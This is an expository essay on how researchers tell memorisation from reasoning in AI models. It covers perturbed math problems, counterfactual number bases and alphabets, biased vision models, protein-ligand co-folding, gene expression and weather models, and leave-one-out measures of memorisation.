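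Memorisation showed more clearly on the simple edits. MATH has a training set, which developers may freely use, and a test set. MetaMath-13B, a model specialised in mathematics, solved 32.3% of the original training problems but only 7.3% of their simple edits. On test problems, it solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the simple edits. The simple edits left the solution method unchanged, yet the model lost more than three quarters of its accuracy on the training problems. The best models showed no similar pattern. The accuracy of o1-mini fell from originals to hard edits by 14.6 points on training problems and 17.4 points on test problems, so the cause was not specific to the official training set.

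Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt before asking the hard version. On balance, the old solution helped. In a control in their appendix, 14 of the 15 models they compared did better on the hard edits after seeing the matching original than after seeing an unrelated solved problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved 49.5% with the matching original and 40.9% with the unrelated problem. Huang and colleagues argue that the worked solution misled the models, because o1-mini got 24 problems wrong that it had previously solved. But o1-mini also solved 24 that it had previously got wrong, and some of these answers would have flipped on an unchanged rerun.

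### Changing a rule instead of a question

A test can also keep the question the same and change the rules, so that the old answer becomes wrong. In base 10, 14 + 37 = 51. In base 9, columns carry at nine instead of ten, so 4 + 7 gives 2 with 1 carried, and the sum is 52. A model that has learned to add columns and carry needs to change only the number at which it carries, but one that has only stored the base-10 sums of two-digit numbers can't work out the new answer.

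In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built eleven tasks of this sort and gave them to GPT-4 and three other models of that year. They treat a task as a function *f*ᵥ(*x*), where *x* is the question and *v* stands for the conditions under which it is asked, such as the number base. Their tests vary *v*, instead of varying *x* as ordinary tests do.

A model might fail simply because it ignored or misunderstood the new rule. To detect this, Wu and colleagues added a *comprehension check*, an easier question whose answer also depends on the rule. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one. The number after 18 is 20, but a model still working in base 10 would say 19. GPT-4's scores were as follows:

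| Base | Comprehension check | Two-digit sums, reasoning step by step | The same, after 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 90.0% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 91.0% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 100% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

Misunderstanding the rule can't account for the gap in base 9. Even if GPT-4 applied the rule wrongly one time in ten and every sum needed it twice, it should have got about 81% right. Difficulty is a more plausible explanation, but familiarity explains the order of the scores better. Programmers write in base 8 and hardly anyone writes in base 9, and without step-by-step reasoning GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 23.4% in base 9. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than in base 10, and base 11 needs an extra symbol, but base 8 should be at least as awkward as base 9 on those grounds. Wu and colleagues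 concede that there may be no objective measure of difficulty.

The last column shows that sixteen worked examples more than doubled the score in base 9, which complicates the case for recitation. Sixteen examples are far too few to cover the thousands of possible sums, so GPT-4 could evidently carry out most of the procedure once the prompt included them. Wu and colleagues emphasise the remaining gap of 11.5 points and conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

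The result was starker in chess, where the researchers swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops, as some variants of the game do, and asked whether four-move openings were legal. GPT-4 correctly judged 87.8% of openings from the usual position and 53.6% from the new one, where guessing gives 50%. Yet it named the new starting squares correctly every time. A comprehension check mainly measures the ability to state a rule, which is different from the ability to apply it over several moves.

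O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) extended the method to a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5, in *MATHEMAGIC*. They took short calculations from the solutions to GSM8K problems and applied one of nine altered rules, such as swapping the meanings of two operators, reversing the digits of every number, or negating the result. A program generates new questions from a random seed, so no model can have been trained on those particular items. The prompt either states the rule or gives examples from which the model has to infer it.

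GPT-5 got 83.7% right when given the rule and no examples, and 96.4% when given the rule and 512 examples. It got 73.3% right when given only eight examples and no rule, and 87.2% with 512. The smaller GPT-4o-mini got 71.4% right with only the rule and 47.2% with only the 512 examples. So the best of these models can mostly set aside ordinary arithmetic when told to. GPT-4 could not reliably do this for base 9 in 2023, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

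O'Brien and colleagues classify the old answer as a *reversion error*. They divide the remaining failures into *novel errors*, which are wrong under both the old and new rules, and responses that the program can't read. For Qwen2.5 72B, a large downloadable model from 2024, reversion errors fell on most of the rules as the number of examples rose, while novel errors became more common. Accuracy alone would not have shown this shift from ignoring the new rule to misapplying it. Training on mathematics made the old rule harder to override. With 64 examples, the general version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 34.7% and the version specialised in mathematics scored 20.4%.

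That last score is no better than a predictor would get by ignoring the rule, because the old answer happens to be right in about a fifth of the questions. One of the paper's own examples has this problem. It swaps the digits 1 and 2, so 123 + 10 becomes 213 + 20 = 233, and swapping them back in the result gives 133, which is also the ordinary answer. A tester would do better to leave out such questions, because they cannot distinguish the two rules.

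Some of the stated rules are also ambiguous. The hint for one of them is that "the numeral system was changed to base 8". The answer key adds in base 10 and converts only the result, which turns 123 + 10 into 205. A careful reader could instead read all the numbers as base 8 and answer 133, which the program would score as a reversion. Examples show which reading the key uses. This may be partly why they raised GPT-5's score by almost 13 points even when it already had the rule.

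### Letters in a new order

Neither of these studies tested people on its arithmetic, so they don't show how much harder the altered rules would make it for someone who understands addition. Puzzles about strings of letters allow that comparison. If *abcd* changes to *abce*, what should *ijkl* change to? Most people answer *ijkm*. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) defend their 2023 claim that GPT-3 beat the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of these puzzles and had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

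Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, had challenged that claim by printing a made-up alphabet, beginning *x y l k w b f z t n j*, before each puzzle. In that alphabet, *w* follows *k*, so *x y l k* changes to *x y l w*. By the same rule, *b f z t* changes to *b f z n*. A solver who used the ordinary alphabet instead would write *b f z u*, so this error can be recognised from the answer.

In the larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) made 28 alphabets by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and others out of symbols such as punctuation marks. They gave 263 people 14 puzzles each, and also gave puzzles to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the simplest puzzles, people did about as well with the made-up alphabets as with the real one, while the accuracy of all three models fell sharply. On more complex puzzles, people and models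 did poorly with either kind of alphabet, and the difference shrank.

The researchers also tested another kind of puzzle, a grid of digits with one entry missing. When they moved the gap from its usual place in the bottom right corner, the models did worse but people did not. Replacing the digits with symbols had little effect on either group, so unfamiliar symbols alone are not enough to make these models do worse.

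Webb and colleagues replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell. They argue that a reordered alphabet tests two things at once. The solver has to see the analogy and also work out where each letter stands in an unfamiliar list, and language models are known to be bad at counting. So they let GPT-4 write and run short programs, which it used to find each letter's position. They also tested 99 people on puzzles that move one step along the alphabet and 97 on puzzles that move two.

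Without code, GPT-4 did much worse than people (*p* ≈ 10⁻¹²), but with code the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.50). Many of its remaining errors were reasonable. The researchers counted 46% that followed a simpler rule that also fitted the example, compared with 39% of the human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

The reply makes it hard to argue that GPT-4 could only solve analogies it had seen before. It is less convincing about counting, because the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than code. The version without code was prompted to give only the answer, while the version with code could write out its reasoning at length, and usually did. The reply did not test GPT-4 reasoning at length without code. If that had also closed the gap, the problem would have been the lack of room to reason, not counting in particular. The reply also tested the version with code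 on only 120 puzzles, so a true difference of several points could have gone undetected.

Lewis and Mitchell's comprehension checks partly address the counting objection. They asked the models which letter came before or after a given one in each made-up alphabet, and the models were usually right. A puzzle that moves one step seems to require little other looking-up. Still, GPT-4 may find a neighbour reliably when asked only for that, but lose track when it must also infer the rule, as it did with the chess pieces. The dispute is about models from 2024 or earlier, and Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left out step-by-step prompts and models trained to reason.

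Hodel and West treat the human scores as a check that the puzzles are sound, not as evidence about the model. That seems right but incomplete. If people solve the changed version, it has an agreed answer and clear instructions. Their scores also give a rough measure of added difficulty, so steady human scores on the simple puzzles are evidence against the idea that a reordered alphabet is just harder. But this measure assumes that the same things are hard for people and for programs. Finding a letter in a printed list takes a person almost no effort, though it may be the hardest step for a language model.

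The human baseline also depends on who takes the test, and this can determine whether a model "exceeds human performance". Lewis and Mitchell recruited participants online, who did better on the simplest original puzzles than the undergraduates had.

### An animal with an extra leg

A model asked about a picture may answer from what it learned in training instead of from the picture itself. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave five models pictures of familiar things with one feature altered, such as a puma with five legs. When they asked the models to count the altered feature, about 75% of the answers matched the normal number. They also asked direct questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" All five models answered every one of these correctly for the unaltered pictures, but their average accuracy on the altered ones was 25.11%.

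The perfect score on the originals is uninformative by itself, since a model that always answers yes would get it too. The answers to the counting question are more useful because the old answer, four, is only one of many possible mistakes. A model that detected the legs poorly and counted at random would also answer three or six. But a model that detected them poorly and relied on prior knowledge of pumas would answer four, which would be a sensible guess about a blurred photograph. Frequent old answers therefore show that prior knowledge determines the response, but not whether the model could detect the fifth leg.

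Removing the background helps to separate these explanations. It raised counting accuracy by 21 points and cut the share of expected answers by 41 points. The legs had not changed, so the models had been able to make out at least some of the extra ones. But correct answers replaced only about half of the expected answers that disappeared. Other mistakes replaced the rest, which suggests that the models also had trouble counting. An empty background makes the legs easier to see and the scene less typical of pumas, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the influence of prior knowledge.

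These figures date from May 2025 and may not hold for later models. *CounterCount* (2026) studies the same bias in how models count the features of pictured objects.

### The misprint objection

Someone who receives a famous riddle with one word changed may reasonably assume the change is a mistake. If people mistype the riddle more often than they alter it on purpose, answering the original version serves most of them better. On this view, giving the original answer reflects a charitable reading and is not evidence of memorisation. Similarly, when people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know it was Noah who had the ark.

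The objection is strongest when the changed item is odd in itself and nobody has explained why. A five-legged puma could be a botched drawing. Even the direct question about it is ambiguous, because a puma is "an animal with 4 legs" in the sense that pumas generally have four. Asking "How many legs can you see in this picture?" would remove the ambiguity. The objection is weak against MATH-Perturb, whose edited problems make complete sense. A reader who had never seen the original would find nothing to correct in a question about three presenters speaking in a specific order. The sentence about demanding talks with great urgency also makes sense on its own.

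Testers can also announce the change. Wu and colleagues name the number base, and the puzzles with reordered alphabets print the alphabet. O'Brien and colleagues tell the model that it is "in a world where mathematical notation has changed". After that, nobody can defend an answer of 51 to a base-9 question by saying that the model was correcting a mistake in the question. However, the announcement also points the model to the feature that a memoriser would overlook. A model that fails despite the warning has a more serious fault, but one that passes might have missed the same change without it. Testers can measure the warning's effect by running both versions.

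When a warning would give too much away, the tester can let the model add comments to its answer. If it replies that pumas have four legs but that this picture seems to show five, it has detected the change, and the scorer should record that reply separately from a bare "four". The tester can also follow up after the answer by asking the model to describe the animal's legs or copy out the puzzle word for word. If it reports the changed detail correctly, it may have taken the change for a mistake. If it reports the familiar version, it missed the change rather than dismissing it as a mistake. The follow-up works best in a fresh conversation, because a model that has just answered "four" may give a description that fits that answer.

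None of this arises for predictors that take measurements instead of questions. For example, when a researcher mutates the site where a drug attaches to a protein, a program that predicts the binding does not have to interpret what a question's author meant.

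## Predictors of molecules, genes and weather

When a researcher replaces the part of a protein that holds a drug, physics determines whether the drug still binds, and a laboratory can measure the result. But measurements are expensive, so researchers often rely on simulations or general chemical knowledge instead, which may leave the right answer uncertain.

### Blocking a binding site

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The links of the chain, called residues, have the same backbone but differ in their side chains. Many drugs work by binding in a pocket of a protein, where the surrounding atoms hold them in place. A small molecule that binds in this way is a *ligand*, and its position and orientation are its *pose*.

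Co-folding models predict the shape of the protein and the pose of the ligand together. The user enters the sequence of amino acids and the chemical structure of the ligand, and the model outputs a position for every atom. Developers train these models mainly on measured structures from a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The usual measure of error is the root-mean-square deviation,

RMSD = √((*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*ₙ²) / *n*),

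where *d*ᵢ is the distance between the predicted and measured positions of atom *i* in a ligand of *n* atoms. Researchers usually count a pose as correct if the RMSD is below 2 ångströms (Å), where one ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre. By that standard Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 got about 81% of poses right on a widely used benchmark, compared with 38% for the best earlier method.

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested whether changing the binding pocket changes the predicted pose. Their first example was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged side chains in the pocket help hold it. The researchers replaced all 11 residues whose side chains came within 3.5 Å of the ATP, in three different ways.

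One version used glycine, whose side chain is a single hydrogen atom, to remove nearly all the side-chain contacts. Another used phenylalanine, whose bulky, water-avoiding rings fill the pocket. The third replaced each residue with a dissimilar one, where the difference between two residues is

*d* = √((Δ*p*/σₚ)² + (Δ*v*/σᵥ)²).

Here Δ*p* is the difference in polarity and Δ*v* the difference in volume, each divided by its standard deviation. Alanine, which is small, was replaced by tryptophan, which is large, and the distance between them is 4.23.

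Masters and colleagues gave these sequences to AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. To estimate how often the ATP should be bound, they ran physics simulations in which it could enter and leave the pocket.

| Residues in the CDK2 pocket | ATP bound in simulation | Where the models put the ATP |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61% | All four in the pocket |
| All 11 replaced by glycine | 42% | All four in the pocket |
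| All 11 replaced by phenylalanine | 0% | Two wholly in the pocket, two shifted but still drawn to it |
| All 11 replaced by dissimilar residues | 0% | All four in the pocket |

The glycine result is weak evidence against the models, because the simulated ATP was still bound 42% of the time. It could still touch the protein's backbone, and nothing blocked its way in, so a model that left the ATP in place may have been right. The other two replacements are proper sensitivity tests, because the simulated ATP no longer bound at all. In several of the predictions, atoms of the protein and the ligand also overlapped, which is physically impossible.

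The models' training data included CDK2 with ATP, so they might have stored that structure. Masters and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the enzyme MEK1 bound to an inhibitor, a complex that was in none of the models' training sets. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 placed the inhibitor in almost the same pose after each of the three replacements. RoseTTAFold All-Atom had misplaced it even in the unaltered protein, so its later predictions are weak evidence. The MEK1 result rules out a stored copy of that exact complex, but not a pattern learned from similar pockets.

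They then made the same three replacements in 285 complexes, using only AlphaFold 3. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80 out of 100, 78% matched the measured pose when the protein was unaltered, and 42% to 52% still matched it after the replacements, depending on the type of replacement. AlphaFold 3 changed the pose in many cases, but kept it in more than half of the complexes it had first predicted correctly. The simulations took too much computing to run on all 285, so it is unclear how many of the ligands should have stayed in place, especially after the glycine replacement.

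These tests treat the whole binding site as one factor and change its 11 residues together. This makes the right answer more certain, because losing a single contact might not dislodge the ligand. But the result does not show which of the 11 residues the models ignored, or how well they would predict the effect of a single mutation, such as one that makes a tumour resistant to a drug.

### Changing the ligand step by step

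Masters and colleagues also kept a protein fixed and changed its ligand. Glucose binds to the enzyme glucose dehydrogenase largely through hydrogen bonds from its five alcohol groups. They added methyl groups to these one at a time. Each methyl group replaces a hydrogen that could form a hydrogen bond, and takes up more space.

In the simulations, unmodified glucose was bound 91% of the time. Adding one methyl group reduced this to 81%, adding two reduced it to 6%, and glucose with three or more was never bound. A model that followed the physics should have kept the sugar in the pocket after the first methyl group was added and moved it out after the second.

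None of the four models did this. Chai-1 moved the sugar out of the pocket after the first methyl group, which Masters and colleagues describe as the expected response, but by their own simulation this was one step too early. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved the sugar out gradually and left it nearby. Boltz-1 reacted least and kept even the fully methylated sugar close to the original site. Chai-1 would have looked right in a test with only the first and last versions of the sugar, but the intermediate versions show that it responds to methyl groups by moving the sugar too early.

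Another series replaced ATP's negatively charged phosphates with positively charged groups, which the pocket should repel. In simulations, none of these ligands bound in the original pose at any of the three charges tested. Yet the first replacement barely changed any model's prediction. At the highest charge, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 placed part of the ligand outside the pocket, while the other two models hardly moved it.

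### Mutations throughout a protein

AlphaFold 3 can also predict the shape of a protein without a ligand. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) used it to predict the shapes of 200 proteins before and after mutation in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*. They replaced 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% or 70% of the residues, choosing disruptive substitutions and favouring the middle of the chain. In a separate test, they deleted up to 10% of the residues.

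The comparison used TM-score, which is 1 for identical structures and at least 0.5 for structures with the same overall fold. After 40% of the residues had changed, single-chain proteins on average kept the same predicted fold. So did more than 40% of multi-chain proteins, although the contacts between their chains changed after far fewer changes to the residues. Most single-chain proteins also kept their predicted fold after losing 10% of their residues. AlphaFold 3's average confidence score was 0.62 after 20% of the residues had changed, above the 0.6 that users commonly treat as high confidence.

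Feldman and colleagues compared each prediction with the model's own prediction for the unmutated protein, not with a measurement of the mutant. For most of the proteins, they assumed that the mutations would change the structure. They had better evidence for 15 proteins that can switch between two folds, because they targeted regions where earlier experiments had shown that mutations cause a switch. AlphaFold 3's predictions again changed little until 40% of the residues had been replaced.

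ESMFold, an older model, was more sensitive. Its predictions changed sharply between 20% and 40% point mutations, while AlphaFold 3's changed similarly only at 70%. For one protein with 40% of its residues mutated, AlphaFold 3's prediction had a TM-score of 0.753 against its original and ESMFold's had 0.293. The two models differed much less after deletions. But Feldman and colleagues say it is still an open question whether ESMFold's new structures are correct.

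AlphaFold searches databases for related proteins, mostly from other species, and lines up their sequences in a *multiple sequence alignment*, while ESMFold uses only the sequence of the protein itself. Masters and colleagues suggest that a search with a mutated sequence usually finds the same relatives as before, leaving much of AlphaFold's input unchanged.

Korbeld, Viliuga and Fürst (2026), in *Limitations of the refolding pipeline for de novo protein design*, tested this explanation on the earlier AlphaFold 2. They made 64 random mutants of each of 50 natural proteins at every level of mutation, and ran the model on them with and without the alignment. With the alignment, over 60% of mutants with 30% of their residues changed still got a confident prediction close to the original structure. Without it, almost none did once 20% had changed. Hiding the alignment's columns at the mutated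 positions made almost no difference, so the remaining columns were enough to keep the prediction close to the original structure.

Part of this contrast may come from weaker predictions rather than better physics. Without the alignment, AlphaFold 2 was less confident even about the natural proteins, so a small loss of confidence could push a mutant below the threshold. Korbeld and colleagues also started from artificial sequences that the model predicted with more confidence. Nearly 60% of those mutants with 10% of their residues changed passed without an alignment, compared with about 10% of the equivalent mutants of natural proteins.

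The alignment may not explain all the binding-site results either. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* found that AlphaFold 3 needed diverse alignments for high accuracy but Chai-1 and Boltz-1 did not. Yet those two models also left the ATP in the altered pocket.

Feldman and colleagues interpret the stability of AlphaFold 3's predictions under mutation as a sign that it may rely on memorised structures. But they found no clear difference between proteins that had relatives in its training set and proteins that did not. If memorised structures were the cause, predictions for proteins with relatives in the training set should have changed less. A general tendency to predict the same shape for related sequences fits the results better, and the alignment supplies related sequences even when the protein is new.

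### The case for the models

Relying on a sequence's relatedness to known proteins works well for natural proteins. Evolution removes most sequences that fail to fold, so the ones in databases usually belong to working proteins, and relatives that differ in more than half of their residues often share a fold. Critics of these tests can fairly say that the mutants are unnatural and resemble nothing in the training data. This explains the failure, but relying on relatedness is still a shortcut. It does little harm to someone studying a natural protein, but it is a serious problem for designers of new proteins, who often use these models to reject sequences that would not fold.

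A second objection is that a co-folding model has to place the ligand somewhere, and its task doesn't include predicting whether the ligand binds. A referee makes this point in the *Peer Review File* published with the paper by Masters and colleagues, calling the result "perhaps unsurprising" for programs designed for pairs known to interact. If no position is good, the original pocket may be a reasonable guess. Masters and colleagues reply that the models can put the ligand anywhere on the protein's surface. The objection also doesn't justify overlapping atoms, which are wrong wherever the ligand belongs.

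A low confidence score from the model could indicate that a ligand doesn't fit. Another referee pointed out that confidence had fallen below 90 for the altered complexes in the first version of the study, and wanted the analysis limited to predictions above 90. Masters and colleagues answered with the results from the 285 complexes, where the share of preserved poses was largely independent of confidence. But their figures cover scores above 80, so they only partly meet the request.

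The same referee asked for experimental evidence that the changes weaken binding, but Masters and colleagues had simulations and no measurements. They also tried a physics calculation that needed less computing. It estimated that ATP would bind more strongly to the pocket filled with phenylalanine (−236 kilojoules per mole) than to the original one (−194). A simple physics program can therefore fail the same test, although the comparison is not entirely fair because the calculation started from AlphaFold 3's predicted structure, which already had a place for the ATP.

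### New ligands in a familiar pocket

Co-folding models have done well on some ligands that were not in their training data. Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, tested them on 551 unpublished structures of ligands bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. Of these, 489 were clear enough to evaluate. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 Å of the measured pose, Boltz-2 placed 53%, and the conventional docking program DOCK3.7 placed 40%. AlphaFold 3's accuracy did not correlate meaningfully with a ligand's chemical similarity to the nearest Mac1 ligand known before the training cutoff.

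Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, found a strong link between how accurately models predict a complex and how similar it is to their training data. Their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, has 2,600 complexes released after the training cutoff of the four models they compared. For each complex, they searched the training data for the most similar one. They calculated similarity by multiplying the share of the pocket that two complexes have in common by the overlap between their ligands' poses. For example, a 90% shared pocket and a 50% overlap give a similarity of 45 out of 100.

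All four models became steadily less accurate as similarity decreased. Walters describes the decline as almost linear in *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*. He says optimists argue that most drug discovery involves well-studied proteins, where the models work, while others expect most new projects to involve unfamiliar proteins.

The less familiar complexes don't seem to be harder as physics problems. Škrinjar and colleagues ran a physics-based docking program, giving it the measured shape of the protein and the location of the pocket, and it did about equally well at every level of similarity. They also tried copying the pose from the most similar training complex and adjusting it slightly. For familiar complexes, this came close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy when only the ligand's RMSD was counted. We should therefore expect a program that mostly copies to score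 highly on familiar complexes.

The Mac1 result and the decline can both be true because the two studies measure similarity differently. Kim and colleagues compared the chemical structures of the ligands. Two ligands can have quite different chemical structures and still occupy the same part of the same pocket, and Škrinjar and colleagues show that standard chemical comparisons miss such cases. Up to 326 Mac1 ligand structures from the same research group were public before the models' training cutoffs. Many of the new ligands would therefore probably count as familiar on the Runs N' Poses scale, though this would have to be calculated.

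All 551 ligands also bind in Mac1's active site, so a model that always chose that pocket would at least get the location right. Changing the ligand is like changing 120 pupils to 160, in that a model can handle either change by habit. Ligands that force the protein into a different shape are a better test of the physics. AlphaFold 3 predicted the altered shape in 4 of 19 cases of one kind and 0 of 20 of another. It often placed the ligand correctly even when it got the protein's shape wrong, which is hard to explain if it had worked out how the two fit together.

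*On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* (Zhang, Friesner and colleagues, 2026) did not find this decline. It tested Boltz-1x on 253 complexes from a large class of drug targets, using only protein families absent from the training data. The model's top prediction was within 2.5 Å of the measured pose in 37% of cases, and accuracy showed no clear trend with similarity to the training data. However, the study measured the similarity of proteins and ligands separately, so it could have missed the overlap of poses that Runs N' Poses measures.

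The errors they found closely resemble those in the altered CDK2 pocket. When a ligand actually bound at a secondary site, Boltz-1x often put it in the main pocket, where most known ligands of such proteins bind. Its confidence score was consistently low in these cases, so it was a useful warning here. Several of the researchers work for Schrödinger, which sells the physics software they recommend for correcting the predictions.

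More training data has helped less than one might expect. Boltz-2 was trained on almost two more years of structures than Boltz-1, but Škrinjar and colleagues found no clear improvement on unfamiliar complexes. Boltz-1x, which adds physical constraints during generation, fixed most of the impossible geometry but did not change the decline in accuracy on unfamiliar complexes. Walters reports in *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For* that two later models, PEARL and a preview of OpenFold3, also perform poorly on complexes unlike their training data.

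### One letter of DNA

Genes differ greatly in their activity, or *expression*, and much of the difference depends on the DNA around them. Enformer, a model from 2021, takes in nearly 200,000 letters of DNA and predicts how active that stretch will be in various tissues. It predicts well which genes are more active than others. It is harder to predict which of two people will have higher expression of the same gene when the DNA around it differs between them.

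A model can predict which genes have higher expression and still get the effect of a variant wrong. Suppose gene A has an average expression of 100 and gene B of 10, and a single-letter variant raises A from 95 to 105. A model that predicts a fall from 105 to 95 has the effect backwards. But it still ranks A far above B in everyone, so it would score nearly full marks on a test that compares genes.

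Two 2023 papers tested how well deep learning models predict differences in gene expression between people from their DNA. *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression from DNA sequence highlights shortcomings*, by Alexander Sasse, Bernard Ng and colleagues, used genomes and gene expression measurements from 839 people. *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models*, by Connie Huang, Richard Shuai and colleagues, made a similar comparison with four models. In both studies, the models explained little of the variation between people and often got the direction of a variant's effect wrong.

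A likely reason is that these models learn from reference genomes, which give one standard sequence for each species. The training data therefore includes thousands of different genes but never two versions of the same gene with different expression. A pattern that separates active genes from inactive ones may not predict what happens when one DNA letter changes. Sasse and colleagues attribute the problem to the models not fully learning the short DNA patterns that control genes and how those patterns work together.

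Comparing people does not cleanly isolate the effect of one letter, because people who differ at that letter usually differ at nearby letters too. DNA passes from parent to child in long blocks. Diet, age and illness also affect expression. These differences limit how well any model can score, but they do not readily explain why a model would predict the wrong direction for a variant whose effect is well established. Researchers can isolate a letter's effect on the model's prediction by changing only that letter in the input, but the measured effect on expression remains confounded unless someone edits the same letter in living cells.

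Newer models do better on single variants. AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, takes up to a million letters of DNA as input. DeepMind reports that, at a cutoff where 90% of its predicted directions are right, AlphaGenome covers about twice as many known expression variants as Borzoi, an earlier model. The remaining variants fall below that cutoff, so the problem of predicting direction is smaller but not solved. DeepMind said at the release that it had not designed or validated AlphaGenome for predictions from personal genomes.

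Another approach is to train on many people's genomes. Ruchir Rastogi and colleagues did this with Enformer in *Fine-tuning sequence-to-expression models on personal genome and transcriptome data* (2024). Predictions improved for new people, but only for genes included in the extra training. This suggests that the model had learned the effects of particular variants rather than a rule for predicting the effects of new ones.

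### Disturbing the weather

Pangu-Weather, a learned weather model built by Huawei, has passed a demanding set of single-change tests. It learned to forecast from about four decades of past weather, without any equations for the physics of air. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2024), Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam started the model from a steady, averaged atmosphere, added one local disturbance, and followed its effects. The real atmosphere is never in such an averaged state, so the model could not have stored the answers.

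They ran four experiments whose outcomes meteorologists know from theory and from physics-based models:

- A steady source of heat in the tropics produced the expected pattern of winds nearby, and large waves that spread towards higher latitudes.
- A disturbance in the winter jet stream over the North Pacific grew into realistic storms with weather fronts.
- A change in the pressure field alone, in air at rest, led within about six hours to winds that balanced the pressure.
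- A weak low-pressure area over the subtropical Atlantic grew into a hurricane, but only if it was deeper than about 5 hectopascals (normal air pressure is about 1,013).

In the hurricane experiment, Hakim and Masanam also set the initial humidity to zero, and no hurricane developed. This is correct, because hurricanes draw their energy from condensing water vapour. A model that had only learned that low pressure in that region comes before a hurricane would have produced one anyway. Hakim and Masanam concluded that Pangu-Weather encodes realistic physics in all four experiments.

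Pangu-Weather had already failed a different test, in which Tobias Selz and George Craig made very small changes to its starting conditions (*Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, 2023). In the real atmosphere, tiny differences should grow very fast at first, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. The differences did not grow this way in Pangu-Weather, which wrongly implied that weather could be predictable without limit. When the initial changes were as large as the uncertainty in present-day measurements, the model's behaviour broadly matched that of physics-based models.

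These results are compatible because the disturbances differ in size. Pangu-Weather learned from weather maps that show storms and jet streams but are too coarse to show the small-scale motions through which tiny errors grow. Later criticism also concerns fine detail. In *On Some Limitations of Current Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (2024), Massimo Bonavita found that Pangu-Weather's forecasts were less physically consistent than those from physics-based models, and that this partly accounted for Pangu-Weather's good scores on standard accuracy measures.

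The hurricane experiment started from an artificial state, but Pangu-Weather's training data included many real hurricanes. The test therefore shows that the model responds correctly to humidity when it forecasts a familiar kind of storm. It does not show whether the model could forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data, and weather models trained without strong storms fail to forecast them.

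## Test items put into training or kept out of it

A tester who changes a question can see how the answer changes, but usually has to guess whether the original was in the model's training data. Researchers who control the training data can avoid this guesswork by training one model with a test item and another without it, then testing both on that item. If only the first model succeeds, its success depends on having trained on the item.

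### Leaving one item out

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, turn this comparison into a number. Take a training method *A*, a set of examples *S*, and one example *i* with input *x*ᵢ and label *y*ᵢ. The amount of memorisation is

mem(*A*, *S*, *i*) = P(*h*₁(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ) − P(*h*₀(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ),

where *h*₁ is a model that the method produces from all of *S*, and *h*₀ is a model that it produces from *S* without example *i*. The formula uses probabilities because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data produce different models.

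Suppose a developer trains 100 small models on a workbook of bus questions, and 100 more on the same workbook with one question missing. The invented results for three different questions might be:

| Question | Models trained with it that give the printed answer | Models trained without it that do | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bus question | 98% | 97% | 0.01 |
| Two seats on each bus are for teachers | 95% | 40% | 0.55 |
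| Printed answer is a misprint | 90% | 1% | 0.89 |

The ordinary question scores almost zero because the rest of the workbook teaches the same method. No method leads to the misprint, so only models that have stored it can reproduce it.

The measure can miss memorisation when the training data contains duplicates. If the workbook prints the teachers question twice, a model trained without one copy can still memorise the other, and the difference falls towards zero. The developer therefore has to remove every near copy, which is difficult.

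Measuring all 50,000 images in a training set this way to within about 0.1 would also take around five million training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 models on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and gave each model a random 70% of the training images. Any given image was in about 2,800 of the training sets and missing from about 1,200, so they could use the same models to measure every image. Fisher wanted the same efficiency from factorial experiments. However, the result describes memorisation in a training set 30% smaller than the full one.

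More than a third of the CIFAR-100 training images had a memorisation value above 0.25. Many of the images with high values were mislabelled or ambiguous, but others were correctly labelled and simply unusual. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, about 32% of the images had values of at least 0.3. Removing them from the training set lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random.

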